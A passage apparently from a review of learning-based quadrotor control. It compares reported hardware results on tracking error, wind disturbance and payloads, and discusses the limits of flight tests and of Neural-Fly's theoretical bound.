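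Most of the other recent hardware results compare controllers with one another. In *Online ResNet-Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Target Tracking* (2025), a drone followed a figure of eight outdoors for 360 seconds. The new adaptive network had 8.75% less tracking error than a simple proportional-derivative controller and 22.81% less than an adaptive controller with a shallow network. The shallow network's error was thus about 18% higher than the simple controller's, so adding a network that learns during flight does not always help. The new network had only 4.76% less error than a deep network without the new design, a difference that a change in wind between flights could produce.

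*End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) tested a small Crazyflie drone holding its position in a strong, persistent wind. The policy solves a small optimisation problem at each step, and training adjusts both its cost function and its estimator of the wind. The trained policy removed the steady position error, while two manually tuned controllers converged more slowly and kept some error throughout the flight. But the manually tuned controllers used a fixed estimator gain, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from a better cost function and how much from a better estimator.

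Other tests cover more kinds of change. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) includes flights in wind, near the ground and with a suspended payload. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its policy on a 39 g drone whose thrust-to-weight ratio was outside the training range, in gusts of up to 2.5 m/s and with a swinging 5 g payload. Each reported error is an average over ten runs. Repeated runs show how much performance varies between flights, whereas six laps of one flight share the same battery, calibration and weather.

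A statistical guarantee specifies a success rate, so testing it takes repeated runs. D'Silva and Tsukamoto's Crazyflie flights met the desired probability, and they test the guarantee more directly than a comparison with another controller would. Harapanahalli and colleagues give numerical limits for their certified drone region but tested the controller only in simulation.

Flight tests cannot show that a bound holds in conditions they did not cover. Neural-Fly's theorem does not limit the drone's thrust, so its bound remains finite however strong the wind force is. The real drone can produce at most 2.2 times its weight in thrust. While holding a constant height, it can push sideways with at most about 1.96 times its weight. If a steady wind pushes harder than this, the drone cannot hold its position, however well it performed at 12.1 m/s.
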